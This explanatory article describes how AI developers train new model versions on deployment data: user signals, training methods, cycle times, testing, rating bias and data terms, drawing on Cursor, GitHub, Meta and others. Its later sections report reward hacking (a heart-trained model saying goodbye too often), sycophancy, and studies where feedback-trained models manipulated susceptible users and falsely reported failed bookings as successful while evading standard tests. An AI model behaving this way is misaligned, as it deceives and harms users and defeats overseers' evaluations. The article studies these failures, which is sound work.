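# How AI developers turn deployment data into frequent model updates

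## How data from use becomes a new model version

Some developers of AI products record how people use and respond to a deployed model, then train the next version on those records. After some testing, they release the new version to the same people, whose use of it produces the records for the next cycle. Some companies repeat this cycle every few months, and at least one has done it several times a day. The length of the cycle largely determines how much testing a developer can do on each version before release.

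Developers usually train a language model and then deploy it "as a static artifact" that gains nothing from its use, according to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026). A model computes its answers from billions of numbers called weights, and it learns, in the sense that matters here, only when someone changes those numbers. Praising a chatbot in mid-conversation, for example, leaves its weights unchanged, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and argues that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. That is probably true in general, but several companies have published accounts of training on what users do.

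### From a keypress to a checkpoint

Suppose a programmer is using an editor in which a model suggests her next change. The model suggests renaming a variable on three lines. She presses Escape to dismiss the suggestion and types something else.

The editor logs the event. A useful log entry contains the code the model was given, the suggestion, her response, and the checkpoint that produced the suggestion. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights that the developer can test and serve to users. Her keypress is a deployment signal, which is any record from real use that indicates how well an output served the user. On its own it is weak evidence, because she may have disliked the rename or may only have wanted to do it later. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the system that the code editor company Cursor built to use these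 signals. Software on the user's computer turns interactions into signals, data pipelines carry the signals to the training system, and a fast deployment path puts the new checkpoint into service.

One training method the developer can now choose is supervised fine-tuning, which changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce a given example answer. The rejected rename is useless as an example, but the code she typed instead might work. In its account of training the model that suggests edits in its Copilot assistant, GitHub says this method is limited because examples of good edits do not explicitly teach a model what makes an edit bad. The choice of examples also matters a great deal. GitHub first tried pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review, and got a model that tended not to edit unfinished code. Pull requests leave out abandoned edits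 and contain almost no cases where the model should suggest nothing. GitHub got better results from recorded editing sessions by volunteers inside the company.

Preference training uses pairs of outputs for the same input, with one marked as better. Here the pair could be the code she typed and the rename she rejected. One common version trains a separate reward model to score outputs, by making the following quantity small over many pairs:

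$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the code on the screen, $y_c$ is the preferred edit, $y_r$ is the rejected edit and $r$ is the score, while $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula gives about 0.69 when both edits get the same score, and about 0.13 when the preferred edit scores two points higher. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for Meta's chat characters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes other methods that skip the reward model and adjust the main model directly from the pairs. The standard example is direct preference optimization (DPO).

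In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer assigns each output a number, the reward, and changes the model's weights so that outputs with a high reward become more likely and outputs with a low reward less likely. This requires neither a pair of outputs nor a correct answer. An accepted suggestion might earn a positive reward and the unwanted rename a negative one. Developers often combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the criteria considered for ChatGPT, and stresses that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour.

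Her one keypress has almost no effect under any of these methods. User responses are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues report that they need large batches to see progress. Each of their rounds starts from billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Training averages over all of these and produces a new set of weights, which the developer saves as a candidate checkpoint.

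### Whose outputs the model trains on

Once the weights have changed, a user's rejection of an output is evidence about an older model. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls training on-policy when the outputs come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, such as an earlier version, a human expert or another model. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training. The survey distinguishes this from the older contrast between online and offline learning, which usually concerns whether new data keep arriving during training.

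Off-policy data can expose a model to behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably, while on-policy data capture the mistakes it makes now. For example, if the new checkpoint has stopped proposing renames and started deleting comments, the old logs will not include those deletions.

A developer can get on-policy outputs without releasing anything, by having the model in training answer stored prompts and a second model grade the answers. GitHub does this with a large reasoning model as the grader. This doesn't work when the reward has to come from real users, because the developer must then deploy each new checkpoint to them to find out what they accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives this as the reason Cursor built a way to deploy checkpoints quickly. Fresh data still helps somewhat when a reward model replaces user feedback. Nie and colleagues trained the same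 starting checkpoint once on prompts from the latest model's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The fresher prompts gave a 10.6% advantage on their measure of how much active users engage.

Developers use deployment data to update models in two ways. In periodic retraining, a developer collects logged interactions over weeks or months, then trains and releases one new version. In near-online reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly deploys a checkpoint, collects users' responses to it, and trains on them within hours or a day.

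### Testing and release

Before any users see the candidate, the developer runs offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed tasks or stored prompts. For the editor, a test could replay the programmer's code and check whether the new checkpoint still proposes the rename. It is harder to find regressions, which are behaviours that are worse in the new version than in the old. A model trained heavily on rejections might drop useful suggestions along with the annoying ones. Training on new material can also overwrite older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, this problem is as inevitable in today's large models as it was in the tiny ones of 35 years ago.

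A blocking test is one that a checkpoint must pass before release. Developers also run other tests only to monitor the results. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its blocking safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. Evaluation coverage is the range of behaviours, users and situations that the tests reach, together with how rare a failure they can detect. Detecting rare failures takes many prompts. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a test set of 1,000 random prompts will miss it about nine times in ten.

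Staff usually try the candidate as well. At GitHub, engineers use each candidate model in their daily work and report what they notice. The developer then runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares results such as how often programmers in each group accept a suggestion. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a growing share of users, perhaps 1% and then 10%, and watches for trouble at each step. The main purpose is to limit how many people a bad version can reach. If trouble appears, the developer can return users to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. This can take time, and OpenAI needed about 24 hours to fully roll back a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

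### Changes that leave the weights alone

The editor's developer could have stopped the unwanted renames without any training by adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. The editor could also have used retrieval, fetching relevant material such as the team's naming rules and adding it to the model's input, or stored a note in memory that this programmer rejects renames. She might then have seen a better suggestion within seconds, from the same checkpoint.

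*Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) sorts such improvements by which layer of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, they change: its weights, its harness (the code, fixed instructions and tools around every copy of the model) or its context (instructions and memories that configure it, often for one user or team). Chase's company sells software for recording what agents do, so he has a commercial interest in all three layers, but the division is sensible. Changes to the harness and the context are quick to make and usually quick to undo. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt first, the night before it began its rollback.

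It is still disputed whether a model's context, its working input, could grow long enough to hold months of experience on the job and make weight updates unnecessary. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues against this, because storing raw experience from more and more users does not scale, whereas compressing experience into weights helps a model to generalise.

Users cannot easily tell one kind of change from another. In the spring of 2026, many complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which was a weight update. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, a change it reversed on April 7. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions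 that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The third change, on April 16, added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the line on April 20.

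The changes affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like a general decline. The same confusion can mislead a developer who sees acceptance fall after releasing a new checkpoint. Unless the developer knows what else in the product changed that week, it may train the model to correct for the wrong cause.

### How long a round takes

Cycle time is the time from collecting data with one checkpoint to serving the next. GitHub updated its edit-suggestion model in April, May and November 2025. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. These gaps between releases only approximate cycle times. GitHub, for example, trains dozens of candidate models a month and never releases most of them. Cursor reports cycle times of about five hours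 for Composer, its coding agent, and 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types.

The central difficulty is fitting data collection, training and evaluation into one cycle. Some tests finish sooner if the developer pays for more computers, because a thousand stored prompts can run in parallel. Other tests can't be sped up this way. Nie and colleagues run each A/B test for seven days, and a team on a five-hour cycle could release more than thirty further checkpoints in that time. If the team instead held back every checkpoint until its test finished, the logs would come from an ageing version and the data would no longer be on-policy.

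A long cycle keeps known faults in use for longer. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and judged none strong enough to replace the May model, so programmers used that model, with its faults, until November. GitHub's decision was probably right, given the candidates. Extra time also does not guarantee better test coverage. Anthropic tested its prompt line for weeks, but those tests did not include the evaluation that exposed the problem.

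Most of the public evidence about these loops comes from engineering posts and staff papers by the companies that run them. The posts from Cursor and GitHub omit logs and reward code, so outsiders cannot rerun the comparisons. They also give changes in acceptance without the underlying rates. Jain reports a 28% higher accept rate for a new Tab model, which could mean a rise from 10% to 12.8% or from 50% to 64%. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more about what their tests had missed, but only after users had noticed the faults. Companies would not have published similar posts about bad updates that they caught quietly or never caught.

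## Choosing which user signals to log and train on

A developer can train only on what it has recorded, so it has to choose signals before a training method. Most signals fall into four kinds. Explicit ratings are judgements a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down. Implicit behaviour is what the user does with an output, such as accepting it, asking for another version or carrying on with the conversation. Later outcomes are what happens to the output afterwards, such as whether a suggested edit is still in the code a week later. Finally, users often say what was wrong in their next message, which a second model can convert into training data.

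| Signal | Volume | Delay | What it fails to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings | Very low | Seconds to minutes | The views of people who don't rate, and faults the rater can't see |
| Implicit behaviour | High | Seconds | Why the user acted, and whether the output was correct |
| Later outcomes | Varies, and many can't be traced to one output | Hours to weeks | How much of the result was due to the model |
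| The next message | Moderate | Until the user replies | The views of people who leave without replying |

Ratings are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart, or "love" reaction, on about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, a developer needs about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts.

Implicit behaviour is much more plentiful than explicit feedback. A programmer accepts or dismisses most of the edits she sees, and Cursor trains its Tab model on those decisions. But the same action can mean different things. Someone who regenerates a chatbot's answer may dislike it or may just want a second one to compare. A long conversation can mean that the user is enjoying it or that the earlier answers failed. A programmer usually accepts a suggestion before she has run the code, so her acceptance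 doesn't show that the code works.

Later outcomes reflect what the AI developer cares about better than quick signals do, but they can arrive too late for frequent updates. Suppose a programmer accepts a suggested function on Monday and deletes it on Thursday. A team that serves a new checkpoint every five hours has released about 14 newer ones by then. Data on whether code survives can therefore inform periodic retraining, but near-online reinforcement learning has to rely mostly on quick signals. This is probably a large, easily overlooked drawback of short update cycles. The deletion is also ambiguous, because the programmer may have removed a good function when the project changed.

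As a compromise, developers can use a slow outcome to choose among quick signals. Han and colleagues compared users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active between days 8 and 14. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These differences are small. If half of all users stay, 8% higher odds means that about 52% stay. The comparison controlled for first-day use of the chatbot, but it is still a correlation, and people who already like the product may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

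### From an event to a training example

The developer first has to match each event to the output that caused it. This is hard because an editor may show several suggestions in two seconds, and an agent makes many requests that its user never sees. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Every request carries a session identifier, and the server treats each new message as a reaction to the previous output in that session. The server also separates the agent's main replies from background requests, such as those that organise its memory, and trains only on the main replies. Otherwise the complaint "that's wrong" could count against a background request. Logging which checkpoint produced each output matters most for outcomes that arrive later, because a different checkpoint is probably in service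 by then.

The developer must also decide how to treat outputs that users didn't rate. Dropping them leaves only a tiny, self-selected sample, while counting them as disapproved labels nearly every answer a failure, including many that people liked. Han and colleagues labeled messages with a heart 1 and those without one 0, then built a set of a million examples in which hearts made up 10%, about a hundred times their natural share. A model trained on this set will overestimate the chance of a heart, but it can still rank one answer above another. However, it ranks answers by how likely they are to attract hearts, and a correct answer about tax rarely attracts one. In a code editor, if a suggestion was visible for only a tenth of a second before the programmer typed over it, she probably never read it, so it is sensible to discard the event.

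Filtering can remove some bad examples but often works less well than developers hope. People seldom put a heart on a refusal, even an appropriate one, so Meta's reward model learned to penalise valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out these cases with a small safety classifier, saw only marginal improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward instead. Hostile users can also corrupt feedback data by rewarding harmful outputs.

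Finally, developers choose the form of the training example. A heart or a thumbs-up rates a single output, so it doesn't supply a preference pair, but it can train a reward model or be used with a method designed for unpaired labels. A regenerated answer may supply a pair if the user shows which version she preferred, for example by continuing from the second. An output that she edits by hand supplies a corrected example, although some of her edits may reflect only what she wanted that day. If she writes "you should have checked the file first", she has also said how to improve, and a developer who records this only as a reward of −1 loses that information.

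### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues took one user signal, the heart, from collection through training to a live test. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three versions, and the heart reward at 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. They then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

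The moderate version received hearts 9.7% more often than the baseline, and the aggressive version 28% more often. The baseline rate was about 0.1%, so a million prompts would produce roughly 1,000 hearts with the baseline, 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 28% rise is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The evidence for the moderate version is weaker, since the 95% confidence interval for its rise runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the test assigned versions by user and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

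Both versions also got worse in ways that the hearts did not measure. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. People often leave a heart on the message that closes a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model had learned to say goodbye without having the pleasant conversation first. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

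Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version and considered the moderate one a healthy balance. That seems generous, since its goodbyes had nearly tripled. They also propose using the heart model to screen new versions before release. Across ten earlier versions, the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But none of those versions had been trained directly to attract hearts, so the correlation is weaker evidence about versions that have been. The score also can't reliably detect a loss of accuracy, because the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

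### Who leaves ratings

Even an honest rating can mislead if the people who rate differ from those who don't. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot and 60,000 of them are satisfied. Only 1% of users leave a rating, and satisfied users are three times as likely to do so as dissatisfied ones. The developer then receives about 818 positive ratings and 182 negative ones, and sees an approval rate of 82%. In general, if $s$ is the true share of satisfied users, the approval rate is

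$$\frac{3s}{3s + (1 - s)}$$

Even a million ratings would only make the 82% estimate more precise, not bring it closer to the true approval rate of 60%. If dissatisfied users were instead three times as likely to rate, the measured approval rate for the same population would be 33%.

When a developer compares two versions, the bias roughly cancels out if the same sorts of people rate both. If satisfaction falls from 60% to 55% and nothing else changes, approval falls from 82% to 79%, so the developer still sees a decline. But suppose the new version is also warmer in tone, and satisfied users are now four times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones. Approval then rises to 83%, although 5,000 more people are dissatisfied. Training on these ratings would favor the warmer version even though it satisfies fewer people. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would partly correct the bias,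 though some of them will ignore the request.

Meta's hearts were also unevenly spread across uses, clustering in conversations about emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing. Among the ten most common uses, the heart-trained versions gained most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet had little influence on the reward but would still have received the more cheerful model.

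### Reading feedback out of the next message

The text of a user's reply contains more information than a rating, but one reply can mix several kinds of feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method called SLIFT for separating them. For example, a user who asked for a short explanation of a scientific idea might reply that one fact is wrong, that the answer is too long and that an analogy from the kitchen would help, and then ask for a poem about something else. SLIFT has the model split the reply into these parts and label each one Fix, Spec or Null.

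The labels depend on the original task. Let $V(x)$ be the set of all valid answers to task $x$, and let $V(x; c)$ be those that also satisfy comment $c$. A comment is a Fix if $V(x; c) = V(x)$, meaning that every valid answer already satisfies it. The factual correction and the length limit are Fixes. A comment is a Spec if only some valid answers satisfy it, as with the kitchen analogy. A comment is Null if it gives no reliable direction for improving the original answer, as with the request for a poem. Nobody can list every valid answer, so the model assigns the labels from a written rubric and will sometimes get them wrong.

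SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model. The first, the Generalist, learns from the Fix comments. Adding those comments to the unchanged model's input shifts the probability it gives to each next word of the logged answer, and the Generalist is trained to produce similar probabilities without the comments. The second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Spec comments. It reads a task and the Generalist's answer, then outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with a short instruction for improving the answer. The split between adapters is meant to keep one user's preference for kitchen analogies from affecting everyone's answers. Neither adapter learns a change from Null comments.

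Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on two sets of feedback. In MemoryBench, another language model simulated the users. Training on this feedback with SLIFT raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from 49.2 to 55.9, while supervised fine-tuning and DPO lowered it slightly, to 48.6 and 47.8. The other set, WildFB, contains feedback from real people in logged conversations. This data is off-policy because the people were reacting to answers written by GPT models. After training on WildFB, a 14-billion-weight Ministral model gained 3.8 points on a test of instruction-following. On held-out requests from real users, the test that most resembled deployment, its win rate against the original logged answers rose by only about 1 point, as judged by another model.

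The likely reason is that simulated users give unusually good feedback. Li and colleagues called feedback fully usable if it responded to the answer, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. MemoryBench had such feedback for 97.0% of tasks and WildFB for 50.4%. After they matched the two sets by type of task, the figures were 96.7% and 54.0%. A method tested only on simulated users will probably lose a good part of its benefit with real ones.

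Li and colleagues also removed all the KEEP examples from the Specialist's training, and the Ministral model's instruction-following score fell from 69.7 to 57.6, well below the roughly 66 it had before any training. A model trained only on complaints can learn to change answers that were already good. GitHub had a similar problem when it trained on pull requests.

OpenClaw-RL divides the signals in user replies into evaluation and direction. A judge model reads the agent's output and the user's reply, then votes several times on whether the output was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0). The majority vote becomes the reward. The judge also checks whether the reply contains a useful correction and condenses any it finds into a hint. For example, "thanks, looks good" produces a reward but no hint.

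To learn from a hint, the system compares the same model with and without the hint in its input. For each likely next word $v$, it computes

$$\Delta(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{prompt, hint}) - \log p(v \mid \text{prompt})$$

If the hint raises the probability of a word from 10% to 40%, then $\Delta$ is about 1.39. Training makes words with a positive $\Delta$ more likely and words with a negative $\Delta$ less likely, even without the hint. A hint can single out the words that should change, whereas a reward applies to the whole reply. Some hints shift the probabilities so much that training becomes unstable, so Wang and colleagues limited $\Delta$ to between -1 and 1 in their experiments with personal agents. They also generate several candidate hints and choose the one that best preserves the model's existing list of likely words. The full method trains on the reward and the hint together.

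In those experiments, a language model played all three users: a student who wanted homework that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. The agent succeeded when its first reply met the user's unstated preference in three consecutive sessions. When the three users shared one model, the full method needed 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for rewards alone and 29.7 for hints alone. When each user had a separate model, the full method needed 15.0. Two systems that stored notes in memory without changing weights both needed 15.1, so weight updates had a clear advantage only when users shared the model. The preferences were also unusually easy to satisfy (the teaching assistant, for example, rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens), so real users would probably take longer to teach the agent what they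 want.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* uses no reward. The model writes down general lessons from text feedback, then trains to behave as if those lessons were in its input. The written lessons worked much better than the raw records, but the experiments used only two text-based games.

### When users approve of harmful answers

All of these methods assume that users approve of answers that are good for them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) studied what happens when some users don't. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, over repeated rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users brought personal problems to a therapy-style chatbot, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such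 as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of making the booking, which is harder to detect. For the therapy chatbot, adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, could not distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users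 from the original. Tests that average over typical prompts will mostly miss behaviour that appears with one user in fifty.

These results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products. A language model supplied every rating, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice.

There is now some evidence from real users. Meta's 2025 test produced a much milder failure, in which the model said goodbye too often. OpenAI used thumbs data in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides the most relevant later finding. It examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for an assistant to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than the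 baseline rate. The finding does not show that training on thumbs-up caused the behaviour, but it supports the assumption Williams and colleagues had to build into their simulation, that some people approve of answers that may harm them.

In a sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, only about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, most often because Claude validated what the user already thought. Waiting for a later signal would not always help, because most users who had apparently acted on a distorted belief still expressed it and showed no regret.

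### Whose interactions a developer may use

Data terms exclude some users' interactions from training. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced on March 25 that the company would start training on interactions with its Copilot assistant on April 24. The change covers users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. Earlier opt-outs from data collection for product improvement still apply.

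GitHub may collect most of the signals in this section. Its list includes the outputs that a user accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, file names, movement between files and thumbs ratings. GitHub does not train on code stored "at rest" in private repositories, but it may train on code from those repositories that Copilot processes while a user is working, unless the user has opted out. GitHub may share the data with affiliates such as its parent company, Microsoft, but says it will not share it with outside AI model providers.

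GitHub excludes the Business and Enterprise plans from training, as well as any repository that an enterprise owns. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that GitHub also excludes students and teachers who get the Pro plan free. Employers' own rules reinforce these exclusions. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only through managed Business or Enterprise licences. Staff may use a personal plan on that code only if they turn training off and get written approval first.

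The training data therefore over-represent individuals working on their own or open-source projects. Programmers in large organisations, who may work with old internal libraries and strict review rules, are mostly missing. People who opt out are missing too, and they probably care more than average about confidentiality. GitHub could give more weight to under-represented users, but not to groups that supply no data. An opt-in rule would make the sample smaller and probably less representative, partly because it would exclude people who never looked at the setting, whom the present rule includes.

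GitHub's partial substitute is data from Microsoft employees. It has already trained on their interactions, which it credits with higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, and it plans to add interactions from its own staff. Both groups work in large organisations, but their habits and code may not resemble those of a bank or a hospital.

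## Periodic retraining on logged interactions

Periodic retraining has long cycles, which give developers time to clean the data, pay people to judge it and test the new model on users. Nie and colleagues have published probably the most detailed account of such a process. Their model plays the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. They built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards, which came out 19 to 41 days apart.

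### Cutting the logs down to a training set

Each generation starts with far more conversations than Meta can use. A first filter removes those that fail safety checks or contain details that could identify someone. A small language model then turns each remaining prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The pipeline uses these embeddings to discard prompts that nearly duplicate others, since ten thousand greetings to a character probably teach the model little more than a hundred would.

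Nie and colleagues then apply quotas to the sample. At least 10% of the prompts must be opening turns, because first impressions matter so much in this product. No character may supply more than 3%, even one with a fifth of all traffic, because the model would otherwise mostly learn to play its most popular characters. They also monitor the balance of languages, regions, conversation lengths and user purposes, and adjust the sample to match either real traffic or a target they have chosen. In setting these targets, they decide whose conversations should count.

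Trained annotators then read the character's description, the conversation and the latest responses. They answer questions about quality, rank pairs of responses by how engaging they are, and rewrite bad ones. Every version of the form included questions about whether the model had refused without good reason and whether it had used a stock phrase. In a separate task, annotators gently challenge a character to see whether it keeps to its instructions. The pipeline drops pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer responses just because they are longer or have more emojis.

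People often disagree about what is engaging. In one experiment, three annotators judged every pair. Training left the reward model's agreement with a randomly chosen annotator at 59 to 60%, but raised its agreement with unanimous judgements from 67% to 71%. Single judgements were therefore good enough to train on but too noisy to show whether the training had worked.

### Why annotators counted for more than users

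The annotators' rankings train a preference model, which supplies the main reward. Nie and colleagues preferred these rankings to user reactions because they could control the quality and mix of the annotated pairs, while user behaviour data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They also trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Only the "continue" and "thumbs-up" predictors performed consistently enough to keep.

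Even those two predictors only help to select training examples. Nie and colleagues judged them unsafe as rewards for reinforcement learning, which would exploit their biases. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give one to the final answer, so a model rewarded for thumbs-up would learn to stop asking. Users also tend to approve of farewells, the same bias that produced the goodbyes in Han and colleagues' experiment. Using the predictors only for selection limits the damage, because a biased predictor may pick the wrong response out of ten reasonable ones but doesn't repeatedly push the model towards more extreme responses within the same round.

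The preference model itself goes out of date quickly. A version trained on data up to September 23, 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8% of pairs from that month's interactive chats, but on only 50.3% of pairs from the October batch, which is about chance. Retraining with the October data raised agreement on that batch to 64.4%. For pairs taken from stored conversations, agreement fell from 72.5% to 57.2%. These drops are a strong reason to retrain the preference model in every cycle. They are also a reason to distrust it, since training uses it to score responses that the chat model has only just learned to write.

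### From the training set to a new version

The first training data come from rejection sampling. For each prompt, the pipeline picks a suitable model from a pool, generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward if it clears a threshold. For example, if three responses score 0.2, 0.9 and 1.4, the pipeline keeps the third when the threshold is 1 and none when it is 1.5. The pool includes versions with 405 billion weights, which Meta doesn't serve to users for efficiency reasons, so the deployed model can learn from a larger model's responses. Nie and colleagues rebuild this dataset from the latest traffic for each new version.

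Supervised fine-tuning then starts from a Llama 3.1 checkpoint with 70 billion weights. The training data combines the selected responses with safety examples, examples that correct known failures, and some of Llama's own training data, which helps preserve general abilities. A short round of DPO follows, which Nie and colleagues treat as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems.

The last step is reinforcement learning on stored prompts, with the preference model supplying the reward. Nie and colleagues first used an online form of DPO for this and later switched to a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of responses to each prompt and compares their scores. In an A/B test, engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people use the characters, was 1.5% higher with GRPO than with online DPO. A penalty discourages the model from moving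 too far from a reference version.

For this step, Nie and colleagues pick the prompts whose responses vary most in score. This suits GRPO, which has no basis for favouring one response over another when every response in a group scores the same. A common alternative is to pick prompts where the model's average reward is low, on the theory that those are the hard ones. But long conversations get lower scores regardless of difficulty, and this method over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold.

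The model can also pick up bad habits from prompts. In one test, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of the conversations it continued. The researchers now clean the prompts as well as the reward data. A harder problem is that training improves only the final response in a stored conversation. The model gets no reward or penalty for how the user would have replied.

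### What the A/B tests found

Before launch, annotators compared each new version with the last one side by side. After launch, Meta switched to live tests, which typically compare the two versions for a week, with 10% of traffic on the new version and another 10% on the current one. Offline checks still come first and include public benchmarks, measures of faults such as false refusals and repetition, and win rates (how often a reward model scores the new version's response above the old one's).

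The live tests have two main outcomes. Breadth is the average share of periods, apparently days, in which a user engages at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among those who engaged at least once:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $S_i$ is user $i$'s total engagement over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Depth alone can be misleading. If 50 people send ten messages each and another 50 send two each, the average is 6. If ten of the light users then leave, the average among the remaining 90 rises 7% to 6.4, although nobody is writing more. Breadth would fall in that case, which is a good reason to report both.

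The lifts below compare each version with the one it was meant to replace. A dagger marks a lift whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Aug 19, 2024 | −0.4%† | +3.5%† | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | Sep 11, 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4%† | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | Sep 30, 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
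| V11 | Oct 25, 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | Nov 25, 2024 | +0.05%† | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | Jan 5, 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | Feb 14, 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | Mar 25, 2025 | +0.4%† | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report a positive lift for seven of eight versions, and at one point say that the lift was positive on both measures. That slightly overstates the results, because V8's breadth fell a little. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) clearly improved on both measures. This is still a good record. Multiplying the eight results together gives a total gain of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth, but this assumes that every gain lasted beyond its test week, which these tests can't show.

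Some of the improvement also had little to do with training on logs. V9 introduced pictures on request, and Nie and colleagues credit that feature with V9's entire lift, a 1.7% gain in breadth. V10 let the model decide for itself when to send a picture, and they call this the main cause of its gain. An A/B test measures the combined effect of everything that changed in a release. The later versions are better evidence of how much the logs contributed, but even there the answer is uncertain.

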